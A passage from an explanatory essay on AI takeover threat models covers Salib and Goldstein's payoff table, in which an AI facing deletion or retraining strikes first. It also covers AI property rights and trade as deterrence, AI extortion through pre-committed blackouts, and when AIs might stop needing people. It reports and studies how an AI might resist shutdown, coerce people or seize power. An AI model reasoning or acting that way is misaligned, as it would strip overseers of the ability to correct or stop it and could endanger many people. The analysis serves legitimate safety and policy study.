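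Superior capability could also outweigh a lot of incoherence. An agent only has to be coherent enough to beat its opponents, who also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Suppose an agent abandons four out of five plans, but half of those it finishes succeed because it is far better at hacking than the defenders are at stopping it. It then succeeds with 10% of the plans it starts. A weaker agent that finishes every plan but succeeds with only 5% of them is half as dangerous per plan.

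This reply works best for plans that take a few days, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It is weaker for plans that must stay secret for a long time, because abandoned attempts leave traces that people can find. Even without a takeover, an accident caused by an incoherent system in charge of a country's electricity could kill many people before anyone regained control.

### Deterrence and bargaining

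A rational opponent may be easier to deal with than an irrational one, because threats and offers affect what it does. Salib and Goldstein build on this idea. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner. Even if an AI shares some of a company's goals, the company has a reason to delete or retrain it, because a replacement that shared more of them would be worth more. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first.

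Salib and Goldstein give the following values to each side's choices. "Attack" includes anything people might do to stop the AI from pursuing its goals, such as switching it off.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI leaves humans alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI won't help, because it already expects people to switch it off and has nothing left to lose.

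They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. No court could enforce a mutual promise never to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, and the gains would add up. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

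This works only if the AI cares enough about later trades. If it valued each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 to it, and it would prefer an attack that gained it 5,000 at once.

The AI must also expect people to keep the peace, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, the AI should cooperate only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to cooperate too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough.

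Overconfidence can make a bargain impossible. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40% of the total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But suppose the AI wrongly believes it has a 90% chance of winning. It will demand at least 72%, while people will still want at least 40%, so no division can satisfy both. Bargaining may therefore fail with overconfident agents, which are also the most likely to attack too early.

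Better ways to make binding promises can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments could use them for extortion. For example, an AI might set up a blackout that would happen automatically unless people met its demands.

Readers of an earlier version of Carlsmith's work disagreed about how attractive peace would be to an AI. One commenter argued that an AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy an enormous number of them, while a war would be wasteful and other AIs might fight back. Another expected misaligned AIs to place almost no value on the peaceful alternatives, because their goals would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. If so, even a poor chance of success could be enough for an AI to attempt a takeover. A third warned that a lawful takeover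 could be just as bad, for instance if AIs spread an ideology that led people to serve them.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could grant AIs rights and still shut down dangerous ones, because the law already has ways to balance rights against each other. It adds that advanced AIs may be less inclined to cooperate if people can delete them at will. In Carlsmith's terms, using the switch only after misconduct makes rogue behaviour less attractive, but using it arbitrarily also makes cooperation less attractive.

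### When an agent no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein expect trade under private-law rights to restrain only moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a conflict. People can control weaker systems anyway, and the strongest could overpower humanity almost without risk.

Trade could remain worthwhile long after AIs had become better than humans at everything. An AI might still pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend its own time on more valuable work. Trade would stop being worthwhile if the AI had so much computing power that it could do the maintenance without giving up any other work, or if it ran short of something that people need to live, such as energy. In a shortage, the resources needed to keep people alive could be worth more to the AI than their work.

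Trade might bring this point sooner, because an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest laws that would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from investing in weapons or political influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is more pessimistic and predicts that a deal with a self-preserving AI would last only until the AI could take over.

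*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs that own property should police one another, because they could match the speed and intelligence of any AI that broke the rules. This might deter a lone attacker. But an AI that enforces the rules to protect its own property has no obvious reason to protect people once it could do as well without them, and it might join the attacker.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that even an acquisitive superintelligence might not destroy humanity. If several superintelligences competed and people could move between them, each would have a reason to treat people fairly well. A single superintelligence that people couldn't escape might act like a rational autocrat, taxing them but keeping them productive because it benefits from what they produce. Even one with no long-term interest in humanity might trade with people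 if they could withhold what they would produce later. People are worse off in each case than in the one before. The autocratic superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, but it would still have taken power from humanity permanently.
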